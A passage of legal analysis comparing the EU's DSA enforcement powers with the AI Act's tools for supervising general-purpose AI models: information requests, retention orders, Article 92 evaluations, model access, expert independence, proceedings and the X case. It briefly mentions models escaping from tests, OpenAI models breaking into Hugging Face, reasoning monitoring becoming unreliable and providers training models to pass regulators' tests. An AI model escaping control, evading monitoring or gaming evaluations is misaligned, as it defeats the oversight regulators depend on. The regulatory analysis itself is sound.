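The Commission rarely uses the DSA's stronger form of information request, the request by decision, and marks only two of the 76 DSA requests on its public list as such. One went to TikTok on 22 April 2024 and the other to X in January 2025. The TikTok decision came five days after an ordinary request, and two days after the decision TikTok suspended features of its TikTok Lite app. The suspension cannot be attributed to the request alone, because on 22 April the Commission also opened a case and announced that it intended to impose interim measures.

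### Interviews and orders to keep documents

Under the DSA, the Commission can also send requests to other businesses and professionals who may know about a suspected breach, including the platform's auditors. Article 91 of the AI Act covers only the model's provider. The Commission could not use it to make Hugging Face hand over its records of the break-in by OpenAI's models, or to question an outside laboratory that had tested them. Hugging Face would probably help anyway, since it was the victim, but a laboratory might have signed a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI.

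Article 68 of the DSA lets the Commission interview anyone who agrees to it and record the conversation, as the text from Prighter shows. Neither Article 91 of the AI Act nor the Procedural Regulation has an equivalent. The AI Office therefore lacks an explicit legal basis for taking a recorded statement, but nothing in the AI Act stops it from meeting an engineer who wants to talk. An engineer who doesn't want to talk can refuse under either law.

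The lack of retention orders is more serious. Article 72 of the DSA lets the Commission issue these orders, which forbid a company to delete documents that the Commission may need. The Commission lists two. It sent one to TikTok on 5 December 2024, 12 days before it opened the case over Romania's election, and the other to X on 17 January 2025, during an existing investigation.

Suppose an AI laboratory deletes its staff's chat messages after 90 days, and one of its models escapes from a test. If the AI Office learns of the escape four months later, the messages from that week are gone. If it learns within days, it can demand the messages before they are deleted, and the laboratory would risk a fine by destroying them. But an information request has to specify what the Office wants, while a retention order can also protect documents the Office does not yet know about.

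Other rules fill part of the gap:

- Article 54 of the AI Act requires a provider based outside the EU to have a representative who keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years after release. This covers the finished documentation, not emails or logs.
- The Procedural Regulation provides for "real or near real-time" sharing of data, for a period that the Commission sets. The Office could use this to get its own copy of new records before the provider deletes them.
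- The Commission can reopen a case if it closed it on the basis of false information.

The Commission might try to order the retention of documents as an interim measure, since the Procedural Regulation does not give a closed list of these measures. It would have to show an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of an infringement, and it may need the documents to get that evidence. A quick, detailed information request is probably the Office's best substitute for such an order.

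### How often DSA requests lead to a case

From October 2023 to 6 November 2026, the European Commission listed 76 information requests to 23 services. This total counts a request once per service, so a single letter to Meta about Facebook and Instagram would count twice. The table groups the services by how many requests they received and whether the Commission had opened formal proceedings against them.

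| Requests received | Services with a case | Services without a case |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok | none |
| 5 | Snapchat | YouTube |
| 4 | X | App Store, Bing, Google Search |
| 3 | Shein | Amazon |
| 2 | AliExpress, Booking.com, Pornhub, Stripchat, Temu, XVideos | Google Play, LinkedIn |
| 1 | none | Google Maps, Google Shopping, Pinterest, Zalando |
| 0 | XNXX | ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox, WhatsApp, Wikipedia |

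Eleven of the 23 services had no case, although they had received 28 requests between them. Google's five services account for 13 of these.

The number of requests a service receives is a poor predictor of whether the Commission will open a case against it. YouTube and Snapchat each received five, four of them on the same days and the other a day apart, but the Commission opened a case only against Snapchat. The 12 services that received requests and faced a case had received an average of three before their first case opened, compared with 2.5 for the services that faced no case. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok have high totals partly because the Commission sent them requests after opening a case. The Commission opened a case against the porn site XNXX without listing any request to it.

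Some requests look more like surveys than signs of suspicion. On 18 January 2024 the Commission sent requests to 17 services, including Google Maps, Google Shopping, Pinterest and Zalando, which received no other request on the list. By November 2024 it had sent requests to 23 of the 25 services then designated, according to *DSA decoded #1* (2024) by the law firm Freshfields.

An information request may achieve its purpose even if it doesn't lead to a case. LinkedIn, for example, switched off an advertising feature after the Commission asked about it. Other companies may have given satisfactory answers, or the Commission may still be deciding whether to open a case. Booking.com had no case until 21 October 2026, more than a year after its last listed request in September 2025.

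Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these happened, because the list gives the dates of requests but not the answers. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), a journal article on the case against X, calls DSA enforcement "substantially opaque" because so few legal documents are public. The list shows no requests after November 2025, although the Commission opened four cases in the following year, so it may have stopped announcing every request.

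AI companies should therefore not read too much into a request alone. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are more pointed than a survey, though, because they followed specific incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office sent them after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

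### What a provider's own documents can show

An information request is a good way to find out whether a document exists, when the company wrote it and whether it contradicts another document. It is much less useful for finding out whether a model is safe, because the provider usually chose the tests and wrote up the results. Under the code of practice, companies also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains. The Commission can fine a provider for a false answer, but a provider can answer accurately by reporting the results of a badly designed test.

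*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) takes an example from OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refuses a task in a test of dangerous abilities, the testers cannot tell whether it could have done the task. OpenAI decided to count refusals as successes, treating the model as capable of the tasks it refused.

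The choice of how to count refusals can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model completes 40 out of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. OpenAI's rule counts refusals as successes, so the model scores 70%. If refusals count as failures, it scores 40%. OpenAI's rule is more cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it. Another company could use the other rule and report 40% just as truthfully. If the AI Office compared the two scores without knowing the rules, it would conclude that the second company's model was much less dangerous.

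The same report describes how monitoring Astra's reasoning became harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway and relied on its alignment (its tendency to behave as intended) as the main safeguard. Martino Lena argues that better science alone cannot settle such a decision, because the decision also depends on what people mean by "harmful" or by a good evaluation. She wants companies to disclose such decisions as judgements instead of presenting them as technical details.

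She proposes that the AI Office own a public taxonomy of the steps in a model's life at which the provider has to make a judgement of this kind. Providers would place each decision in the taxonomy and state the principle behind it. The Office would not tell them what to decide, but it could compare how companies count refusals and ask the outliers to explain their methods. She suggests adding the taxonomy to the next revision of the code of practice.

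The taxonomy would mainly help the Office make comparisons and discover choices it did not know about. Article 91 already lets the Office ask a provider for any information needed to assess compliance, including how the provider counts refusals, but the Office has to think of the question first.

The taxonomy would not automatically cover every large provider, because Meta has not signed the code. Companies could fill in their entries with stock phrases, or give a respectable reason for a decision they really made to meet a launch date. The Office would have trouble disproving the stated reason without internal emails, which it would have to request separately. The taxonomy could also miss choices that nobody foresaw when the Office drew it up, which is likely when companies release new models every few months.

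Even an honest and complete entry would show the Office only how OpenAI counted the refusals. To find out whether Astra can do the tasks it refused, someone has to test a version without the training that makes it refuse.

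## Testing the model or inspecting the platform

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office run its own tests on a model, so it would not have to rely on OpenAI's tests to learn what GPT-6 Astra can do. The DSA's nearest equivalents let the Commission enter a platform's offices (Article 69) and demand access to its databases and algorithms (Article 72).

### When the AI Office can test a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for evaluating a model. The AI Office can test any general-purpose AI model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if it has first requested documents under Article 91 and the information it gathered is "insufficient". The Office can also test a model that poses systemic risk to investigate that risk, "in particular" after a qualified alert. This second ground requires neither an earlier request for documents nor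 a suspicion that the provider broke the law.

The Act does not define "insufficient", so a provider could argue that the Office should have sent more questions before asking for access to the model. The Office could often rightly reply that more documents cannot correct a badly designed test. For the most powerful models, it can avoid the argument by citing systemic risk as its reason for seeking access instead.

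The Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation on either ground. The Office does not have to follow the Board's advice, and Article 92 sets no deadline for the Board's reply. National governments therefore hear about an evaluation in advance but cannot block it.

Before requesting access to a model, the Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. These talks can help the Office find out which version to request, since a company may keep several. The request must give reasons and include the details required in a request for information, such as a deadline and a warning of fines.

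Before August 2026 the Commission could get access to a company's AI model only if the company offered it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its model GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission welcomed the offer, but a company that volunteers access can choose which model to share and on what terms.

### How much access the Commission can demand

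Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), through source code and through "further appropriate technical means". Article 2 of the Procedural Regulation is much more specific. It lets the Commission ask for:

- an API, through which testers send the model questions and read its answers, much as a paying customer would
- source code, which can show how the company built the model or how its safety filters work
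- the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with which testers could run a copy and retrain it to stop refusing
- the infrastructure that hosts the model, where they could check how well the company protects it against theft
- the "system state" during a conversation, which they could inspect and change to see how the model's behaviour changes

The list is open-ended, so the Commission can ask for all the access the provider's own employees have, and for more. This would matter in a case like Astra's, because if a company's staff use a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse requests, the Commission can ask for that version too.

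The European Commission can also set minimum technical requirements, including for latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how much work it can handle at once). For example, testing a model on 100 tasks, with 20 half-hour attempts at each, would take 1,000 hours if the attempts ran one at a time. If the provider allows five attempts at a time, the test takes 200 hours, or more than eight days, while allowing 50 reduces it to 20 hours. A provider could otherwise grant access but make a thorough test impractical, so the regulation also forbids constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation.

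The Commission can require a provider to switch off any logging of what the testers do, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. A provider that could read the test questions might train the model to pass the test, or work out what the AI Office suspects.

It is less clear whether the Office can test a model before its release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A company could argue that Article 92 does not yet cover such a model. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that arise during development, and that it cannot supervise this duty without seeing the models.

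### Who carries out the tests

The AI Office can use its own staff to evaluate models. Most people in its AI safety unit have technical backgrounds, according to a parliamentary answer reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But the unit is small for the task of evaluating every leading model, particularly if a case needs a specialist in a field such as virology.

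The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation for it. Under Article 4 of the Procedural Regulation, it can select them through a call for applications or from a standing list built through such a call. It can also hire experts through public procurement or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Direct appointment is probably the quickest route if no standing list exists.

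An expert has to be independent of every AI provider, including competitors of the company under evaluation. To judge this, the European Commission looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, at any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission, and at contracts with any provider over "at least the 12 months prior". If a testing firm finished a paid job for Google in October 2026 and the Commission wants to use the firm in March 2027 to evaluate an OpenAI model, it has to take the Google contract into account. If the job had ended in January 2026, the Commission could still consider it but would not have to.

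A recent contract with an AI company does not automatically disqualify an expert. This flexibility is useful because working with the companies that make frontier models is one of the best ways to learn how to test them. A strict ban could leave the Commission with independent experts who have never tested an unreleased model. But the Commission decides case by case how much independence to give up for experience, and the regulation does not require it to publish its reasons.

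### What industry objected to

CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, asked for many changes when the Commission consulted on its draft of the Procedural Regulation. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) called the proposed access "unlimited" and argued that the Commission should normally use an API and treat access to a model as a last resort. The table compares the association's main objections with the final text.

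| Objection to the draft | Final text |
|---|---|
| Access to models is unlimited, and APIs should come first | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", but the full list remains and APIs have no priority |
| Providers cannot formally object to an expert | Providers can submit "reasoned observations" about an expert |
| One expert may test several competing companies | Still allowed, but the Commission must consider earlier appointments |
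| The Commission may appoint panel members directly | Still allowed |
| Experts need stricter security and deletion rules | The AI Act's rules on protecting and deleting data apply to experts |
| Providers have no say in how they share real-time data | The Commission may invite them to suggest a method |
| 14 days is too short to answer preliminary findings | At least 21 days |

The companies gained more on procedure than on access, though some of the procedural gains are modest. The Commission may dismiss an expert after a provider's objection only if the provider can "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert is unsuitable. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) confirms that the draft set a minimum of 14 days for replies to preliminary findings. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and two months in complex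 cases.

Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts from the panel to conduct evaluations, so CCIA Europe's objection that the AI Act does not give the panel this task is weak. It is still reasonable to worry about a member who votes for an alert and then tests the same model, because that member has already taken a position on it. The Commission could avoid this problem by choosing someone who did not work on the alert.

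The objection to switching off logs is stronger, because a laboratory uses logs to detect intruders and Article 55 requires it to protect a model with systemic risk against cyberattack. Without a record of who connects to the weights, the laboratory could be unable to distinguish a tester from a thief using the tester's password. CCIA Europe described the draft as allowing the Commission to have logging measures disabled and removed, and suggested controlled test environments that keep the logs running.

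The final text of the regulation mentions only disabling logs, and only "to the extent necessary". This allows a compromise in which the company records who connects and how much data leaves the building, but not the questions or the answers. The regulation does not require this compromise, so the Commission would have to write it into each access decision.

### One evaluation from start to finish

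Suppose a company reported that its model scored 40% on 100 dangerous tasks, counting the model's 30 refusals as failures. The AI Office now wants to know what the model would do if it did not refuse.

1. The AI Office decides that the documents are insufficient. The company has answered its questions truthfully, but its reports do not show how the model performs on the 30 tasks it refused.
2. The Office consults the AI Board. Some members think that another request for information would be enough. The Office considers their view and decides to go ahead.
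3. The Office invites the company to a structured dialogue and learns that the company's own testers use a version of the model without the refusal training.
4. The Commission decides to appoint two cybersecurity experts from the scientific panel. The company objects that one of them had a contract with a competitor eight months ago. The Commission decides whether the objection is serious enough and, in this case, chooses someone else.
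5. The Commission adopts a decision requesting access. It names the version without refusal training, asks for 50 attempts at a time, sets a deadline and requires the company to stop recording the test questions. The company has to provide the access or risk a fine.
6. The experts choose the test methods within the task the Commission has given them. The model completes 24 of the 30 tasks it had refused, which raises its score from 40% to 64%.
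7. The experts write up the result, and the AI Office decides what to do with it. It could close the matter, ask the company to reduce the risk, or use the result as evidence in a case.

The last step, reporting the findings, is the least regulated. Neither Article 92 nor the Procedural Regulation requires a written report, although the Office would be unwise to act without one. They also don't specify who signs the report, whether the company can comment on a draft, or whether the public can see it.

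An early chance to comment would help both sides. For example, the company might notice that the graders had marked a half-finished attack as a success, and the Office could correct the score before relying on it. Under the Procedural Regulation, the company's first guaranteed chance to reply comes with the preliminary findings, when the European Commission must also provide the documents they cite. If the case never gets that far, the company may never see the report.

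### Evaluators who work inside companies

An evaluation under Article 92 requires a legal ground, a consultation and an access decision, so it is a slow way to track a model that changes every few weeks. In late 2026 the AI Office was also working on standards for outside evaluators that companies bring in themselves.

On 15 July the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, reports that participants liked the proposal but wanted clearer criteria, including for financial independence. The Office wants evaluators who know the field and are free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence", though such independence is difficult to achieve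 when the provider pays them.

These standards do not apply to the experts the Commission appoints under Article 92. The invitation to the workshop, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), expressly excluded them. It is odd to develop a detailed score for evaluators chosen by companies while holding the Commission's own experts to a more general test of independence. The Commission could reasonably use the same criteria when it next calls for experts.

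Some of this work began well before enforcement. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that a network of evaluators had reviewed outside tests of leading companies' models at a workshop, and that the results would inform the EU's rules on evaluations (*AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*).

On 27 November 2026 the Office turned to "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's over an extended period. They can use internal models and systems, read documents and talk to staff. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office invited proposals for an online workshop in January 2027. Many of the basic terms are still open, such as:

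- whether evaluators should see training data, incident records and models that only staff can use
- whether they should stay permanently or visit periodically
- on what grounds a company could delay or redact their reports
- who should grade the evaluators, and whether this could be a regulator such as the AI Office

Embedded evaluators could notice things that a test under Article 92 would miss. If a model escaped during an internal experiment, they might hear about it from colleagues the next day. The Office, however, would need to know that something had happened before it asked for access. Article 2 of the Procedural Regulation also covers access to the model, its code and its infrastructure, but does not give the Commission's experts a right to question staff.

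Evaluators who spend months in a company may come to depend on its goodwill or hope to be hired by it. The Office has listed cooling-off periods and staff rotation as possible topics for the workshop. The Office would also have to make sure that it receives the findings. It can demand an evaluator's report only from the company, so a warning the evaluator gave in conversation could be hard to obtain.

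Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that Hungary's science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted a proposed EU Frontier AI Safety Team at a ministers' meeting in Brussels on 1 December. Its experts would join companies' work while a model was still being developed and tested. They would assess the model's risks and could slow or stop its development. Hungary had first set out its ideas in an informal discussion paper in October.

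Tanács pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just made similar suggestions about bringing in outside experts, but argued that voluntary promises from companies were not enough. The Hungarian team would solve the problem of evaluators who can only watch, but it would probably need new legislation, because Article 92 covers testing a model but not a permanent presence in a laboratory with power over its work. The EU would also need a way to make American companies comply, most likely by making compliance a condition of access to the European market.

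### Inspecting a platform

Under Article 69 of the DSA, the Commission can inspect the premises of very large platforms and search engines, and of other businesses that may have relevant information. Its officials can examine and copy paper or electronic business records (text from Prighter). They can ask for explanations of the company's algorithms and business practices, record the answers, and seal rooms.

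An inspection is a good way to find documents that a company would rather not hand over. Officials can look through records themselves instead of describing in advance what they want, and an unexpected visit leaves the company less time to delete anything. An inspection could, for example, turn up emails in which an engineer warned that a new feature would harm children and a manager told her to launch it anyway.

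The AI Office has no equivalent power to inspect model providers' premises. Article 92 would let it run a model thousands of times, but not search the provider's offices for emails. It could use its separate powers over AI systems to inspect OpenAI's premises in a case about ChatGPT. That inspection might also reveal something about the underlying model, but OpenAI could object if the Office used it mainly to build a case about the model. Much of the evidence may also be inaccessible because the largest AI laboratories are in the United States, where Commission officials have no right to enter their offices.

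Article 72 of the Digital Services Act is closer to a model evaluation than an inspection is. The Commission can order a platform to give it access to its databases and algorithms and explain how they work. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors to help. Unlike Article 92 of the AI Act, Article 72 doesn't require the Commission to consult a board of national representatives first or show that the company's documents were insufficient. It also lacks the Procedural Regulation's detailed list of types of technical access, so the Commission has to work out more of the terms with each platform.

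### The request for access to X's interfaces

On 17 January 2025 the Commission asked X for access to some of its commercial APIs, which businesses use to collect posts and related data. The request was part of an investigation into X's recommendation system, which chooses the posts people see. According to CDE Almería's *Commission directs additional investigative measures to X in ongoing Digital Services Act*, the Commission wanted to study how X moderates content and how accounts go viral.

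On the same day, the Commission also sent X a retention order and requested internal documents about its recommender system by 15 February. The order covered planned changes to the system until the end of 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued additional investigatory measures regarding X's recommender system*.

It made sense to combine the APIs with internal documents and retained records, because the APIs could show what happened on X but not necessarily why. Suppose the Commission compared 1,000 posts from each of two political parties and found that one party's posts had three times as many views. X might have promoted those posts, or people might have shared them more. The internal documents could show whether the algorithm favoured certain accounts, and the retained records could show whether X changed the algorithm after the investigation began.

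A model evaluation can reveal abilities that no customer has ever tried to use. If a model breaks into a simulated power company network, the AI Office knows that the model can do it. A failed attempt proves less, because better instructions or more computing time might have led to success. A platform's records would be little help in finding such abilities, since they contain only what users have already done.

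For harms that depend on the number of users, the platform's records are often better evidence than tests of the model. Suppose ChatGPT encouraged self-harm in one of every 100,000 conversations. If each of its 159.1 million monthly users in the EU had one conversation a month, this would happen about 1,600 times a month. An evaluation with 2,000 realistic test conversations would have about a 2% chance of producing even one case.

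## Formal proceedings and the rights of the company

If documents or tests suggest that a company broke the law, the Commission can open formal proceedings, which can end in a fine. Opening proceedings gives the Commission few new powers, because both laws already let it investigate. Most of the company's rights begin later, when the Commission sends its preliminary findings.

### What opening a case changes

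Article 65 of the DSA lets the European Commission demand documents, inspect offices and examine algorithms before it opens a case. Article 5(2) of the Procedural Regulation lets it use all its AI Act powers over models before opening a case, including the power to request changes to a model. A provider could therefore hand over documents, let the AI Office test its model and even have to withdraw it without facing formal proceedings. The Commission seems to need a formal case only to impose a fine.

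Opening formal proceedings matters more under the DSA, because the Commission must do so before it can adopt a non-compliance decision, accept binding commitments or order interim measures.

Opening proceedings also affects national regulators. Under Article 66 of the DSA (Council of the European Union text), the Commission must notify the company, the Digital Services Coordinators and the European Board for Digital Services, on which the coordinators sit. The coordinators must then send the Commission any information they hold about the suspected breach, and they lose their power to pursue it. The AI Act needs no such rule for models because only the Commission enforces the duties that apply to them.

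Opening a case does not establish a breach, and the company does not have to change anything yet. It probably cannot challenge the opening in court. In *IBM v Commission* (1981), the Court of Justice held that a company could not challenge the opening of a competition case or the Commission's written objections, because these were only steps towards a decision. The company has to wait for the decision and then raise any errors made in the earlier steps.

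### Preliminary findings and the reply

The preliminary findings set out the Commission's case against the company. In a DSA case, Article 73 requires the Commission to explain in the findings which measures it is considering or thinks the company should take, and the company can comment on those measures too. A model provider has a right to comment only on the findings.

This difference fits the way the two kinds of case end. In a DSA non-compliance decision, the Commission finds a breach, orders the company to end it and may impose a fine. Under the Procedural Regulation, the Commission either fines the company or closes the case. It requests any changes to the model separately, under Article 93 of the AI Act.

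A platform has at least 14 days to reply to the Commission's findings, and a model provider has at least 21. A model provider's period starts on the working day after it receives the findings, so a provider that received them on Tuesday 2 February 2027 would have until at least 23 February. The Commission can set a longer period or extend it on request, and it may ignore a late reply.

A company that sends its reply on the last evening may miss the deadline, because a digital document counts as received on the day the Commission sends its acknowledgement. A file that is unreadable or contains a virus does not count as received, although the Commission must give the sender a chance to fix it.

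The reply can be at most 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or 235,000 characters in all. Annexes do not count if they contain only evidence. The DSA has the same limit, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* lets a company ask for more pages if it shows that the issues are too complex for that limit. CCIA Europe asked for the same option in AI Act cases but did not get it.

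Fifty pages should be enough for a dispute over a missing training summary, but could be too few for one over whether a laboratory properly tested its model for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. There is no obvious reason why a case about a frontier model should have less flexibility than one about an online shop.

In a DSA case, the European Board for Digital Services also comments on the preliminary findings, within the same period as the company. Each member state has one vote, and the Commission chairs the Board but cannot vote. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's views but does not have to follow them. The Procedural Regulation gives the AI Board no such role, so national governments have less influence over a fine on a model provider.

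### Who can read the evidence

A company can ask to see the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings. It gets every document that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out. The rest of the file, without redactions, is open only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company has named in advance.

These advisers cannot show the documents to their client or discuss the contents with it. If they take a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, they must tell the Commission and give assurances that they no longer have access to the documents.

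If the AI Office built a case against OpenAI partly on test results from Anthropic, OpenAI's outside experts could read the full results, but they could not ask the engineers who trained OpenAI's model whether the comparison was fair. The experts would have one week from receiving access to request a version that OpenAI could see, and the Commission would grant the request only if OpenAI needed that version to defend itself properly. This protects Anthropic's secrets but keeps the evidence from OpenAI's engineers, who are best able to find mistakes in it.

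The Commission can withhold a document even from the outside advisers in exceptional circumstances. These advisers also have no right to see internal documents or correspondence of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel. A company might therefore never see the qualified alert that started its case, unless the Commission needs it to prove the breach.

CCIA Europe worried about the opposite problem, that source code and other secrets in the file would reach too many people. The Commission can require whoever supplied a document to justify each confidentiality claim and provide a redacted version. A supplier that does not respond risks losing the protection. If the Commission rejects a claim, the supplier has one week to object. The Commission must then wait at least a week after its formal decision before disclosing the document. CCIA Europe wanted longer deadlines when many documents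 are disputed, which seems reasonable because one case could involve thousands of pages.

### Closing, reopening and deadlines

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine on a model provider, it must close the case by a formal decision. When the case began with a complaint from a downstream provider, that company can give its views first. Under Article 6 of the Procedural Regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed case if, for example, the provider breaks a binding commitment or there is "a significant change to the systemic risks" of the model. The DSA provides for reopening only when a case ended with commitments.

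The Commission could reopen a case after clearing a model. For example, it might clear a model that cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, then reopen the case a year later because the provider has connected the model to tools that make such an attack possible. CCIA Europe objected that this leaves companies in permanent uncertainty and wanted reopening limited to significant new evidence. The objection has some merit, because the regulation's list of reasons for reopening a case is not exhaustive. But the Commission could usually open a new case instead, so the rule probably adds little to a company's risk.

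The two laws set deadlines for some steps and none for others.

| Step | DSA | AI Act, models |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a case | no deadline | no deadline |
| Preliminary findings | no deadline | no deadline |
| Company's reply | at least 14 days | at least 21 days |
| National regulators' views on the findings | same period as the reply | no such step |
| Final decision or closure | no deadline | no deadline |
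| Board's opinion on the company's action plan | one month | no such step |
| Commission's decision on the plan | one month after the opinion | no such step |

The time limits in the law therefore account for little of a case's length. In theory, the Commission could fine a model provider about three weeks after sending its findings. In practice, it must first settle disputes over confidential documents, study the reply and write a decision that can withstand a court challenge. None of these steps has a time limit.

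The only outer limit is the five-year limitation period, which investigative steps can extend to ten years. The DSA has the same rule, except that steps by a national coordinator also restart the period. CCIA Europe wanted investigative steps in AI Act cases to pause the period instead of restarting it, but the final text kept the restart.

If a breach continues, the five-year period for imposing a fine does not start until the breach ends. For a provider that has never published its training summary, the period has not started, even if the case has been open for years. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. A model may be obsolete long before these periods expire, so they put little pressure on the Commission to finish quickly.

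### The case against X

The case against X has gone through nearly every step of the procedure and led to the first non-compliance decision under the DSA. The Commission began on 12 October 2023, five days after Hamas attacked Israel, by requesting information about terrorist content, hate speech and disinformation. It opened formal proceedings on 18 December.

On 12 July 2024, the Commission sent X preliminary findings on three narrower matters. On 5 December 2025, almost 17 months later, it found that X had broken the law on all three and fined the company €120 million.

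- **The blue checkmark.** Anyone could buy the mark that used to show that Twitter had verified an account. The Commission considered this deceptive because, as Euronews' *Elon Musk's X proposes verification fix to resolve €120M EU dispute, report* (2026) explains, the mark could make users think that an account was reliable.
- **The advertising archive.** X's public archive of advertisements did not meet the disclosure rules in Article 39, according to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*.
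- **Data for researchers.** X used restrictive eligibility rules, reviewed applications slowly, set tight quotas and banned researchers from collecting public posts automatically. The Commission also rejected X's narrow reading of "systemic risk", which would have limited the research that qualified for access, as Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports.

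The original concerns are still unresolved. Digital Watch's *EU targets X for breaking the Digital Services Act* reported that the Commission was continuing to investigate X over illegal content and information manipulation. In January 2026 the Commission also began investigating the chatbot Grok and X's recommender systems.

The Commission probably decided the three narrower matters first because they were easier to prove. It could compare X's advertising archive with the law's list of requirements. But to show that X did too little about disinformation, it would have to establish how serious the risk was, what X did about it and what would have been enough.

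The decision gave X 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmark and 90 to submit an action plan on the other two breaches. The procedures differ because Article 75 of the DSA requires an action plan, with an audit and an opinion from the Board, only for breaches of the extra duties of very large services. The checkmark breached the ban on deceptive design, which applies to smaller platforms too. X proposed a change to the checkmark by March 2026.

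In its action plan, X promised to improve the search function of its advertising archive and allow automated access to it. It also promised to screen researchers' applications faster, give them data for free and stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping public posts. An independent auditor will check the changes, and X must carry out any recommendations.

On 15 June 2026, the Board found the proposed changes partially adequate but considered the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The Commission still accepted the plan a month later, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). In response to the criticism, it clarified several points that X has to consider when carrying out the plan. These clarifications may be enough, but the episode shows how little "utmost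 account" binds the Commission when it disagrees with national regulators.

X has six months to carry out the plan, until about mid-January 2027, and the audit will follow. Almost three years after the Commission opened the case, X is still working on the remedies for the simpler half of the case.

### Taking the Commission to court

A company can challenge a final decision in the EU's General Court, then appeal to the Court of Justice on questions of law. Article 81 of the DSA lets the judges cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and Article 101 of the AI Act gives them the same power over fines on model providers. They can annul other parts of a decision, such as the finding of a breach, but cannot rewrite them.

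Three actions against the X decision reached the General Court on 16 February 2026. Elon Musk brought one, X.AI Holdings brought another, and X Internet Unlimited Company and X Holdings jointly brought the third (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026, *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*). The United States has announced that it will join Musk's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The court has not yet ruled.

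*Action brought on 16 February 2026* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) summarises X.AI Holdings' eight arguments. Several concern who was responsible. The Commission treated Musk and his companies as one economic unit, but X.AI Holdings argues that the DSA lets the Commission punish only the provider of the service. The company also objects that the fine covers a period before the company existed. Other arguments dispute the Commission's reading of the rules on deceptive design, advertising archives and researchers' access.

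The argument that matters most for AI companies is procedural. X.AI Holdings says that the Commission never properly notified the company of the objections, relied on undisclosed evidence and refused full access to the file. The rules on file access in AI Act cases copy the DSA's almost word for word. If the court found fault with the DSA rules themselves, the Commission would probably have to change both sets, but if it found only that officials had misapplied them to X.AI Holdings, the AI Act rules would not be affected.

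Challenging a decision in court does not suspend it. X had to prepare its action plan while its lawyers argued that there was no breach to remedy. A company that wants a suspension must apply for one separately, and A&L Goodbody's *EU General Courts refuse interim measures to suspend DSA obligations* shows that suspensions are hard to get. In September 2023 the General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish an advertising archive, but the Court of Justice overturned that order the following year. The owners of Pornhub and XVideos had applied for a similar suspension 26 days before that reversal, and the General Court refused them.

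An AI company forced to withdraw a model might have a better argument for urgency, because it could lose customers for good, which is worse than having to publish some information about advertisers. But the judges would weigh that loss against the danger the Commission had identified, and few would want to let a model back on the market while experts disputed whether it could help someone build a weapon.

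### What the rulings on designations show

The courts have so far backed the Commission in every ruling on whether a service is very large. In September 2025 the General Court rejected a challenge from the online fashion shop Zalando, which sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers. Only the part of the site that offers other sellers' goods counts as an online platform. Zalando estimated from sales figures that this part had about 30 million users, below the threshold of 45 million. The Commission counted all 83 million people who used the site.

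The judges accepted the larger number because Zalando could not show which visitors had seen other sellers' products (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation*, 2025). They also rejected arguments that the rules were too vague, treated companies unequally or were disproportionate.

Amazon lost *Amazon v Commission* in November 2025, according to King and Van Standen (2025). Both companies have appealed, and Peers notes that the Commission has also appealed in the Amazon case. Challenges by Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos were still pending in October 2026.

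The Stripchat case is unusual because the Commission had already ended the site's designation in May 2025. Its operator, Technius, still wanted the General Court to annul the original decision, arguing that new user figures showed the site should never have been in the top category (Brandstätter, 2025). The court agreed that Technius still had an interest in a ruling but rejected its case on 14 October 2026. The headings in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) show that the dispute also covered the right to be heard and the duty to give reasons.

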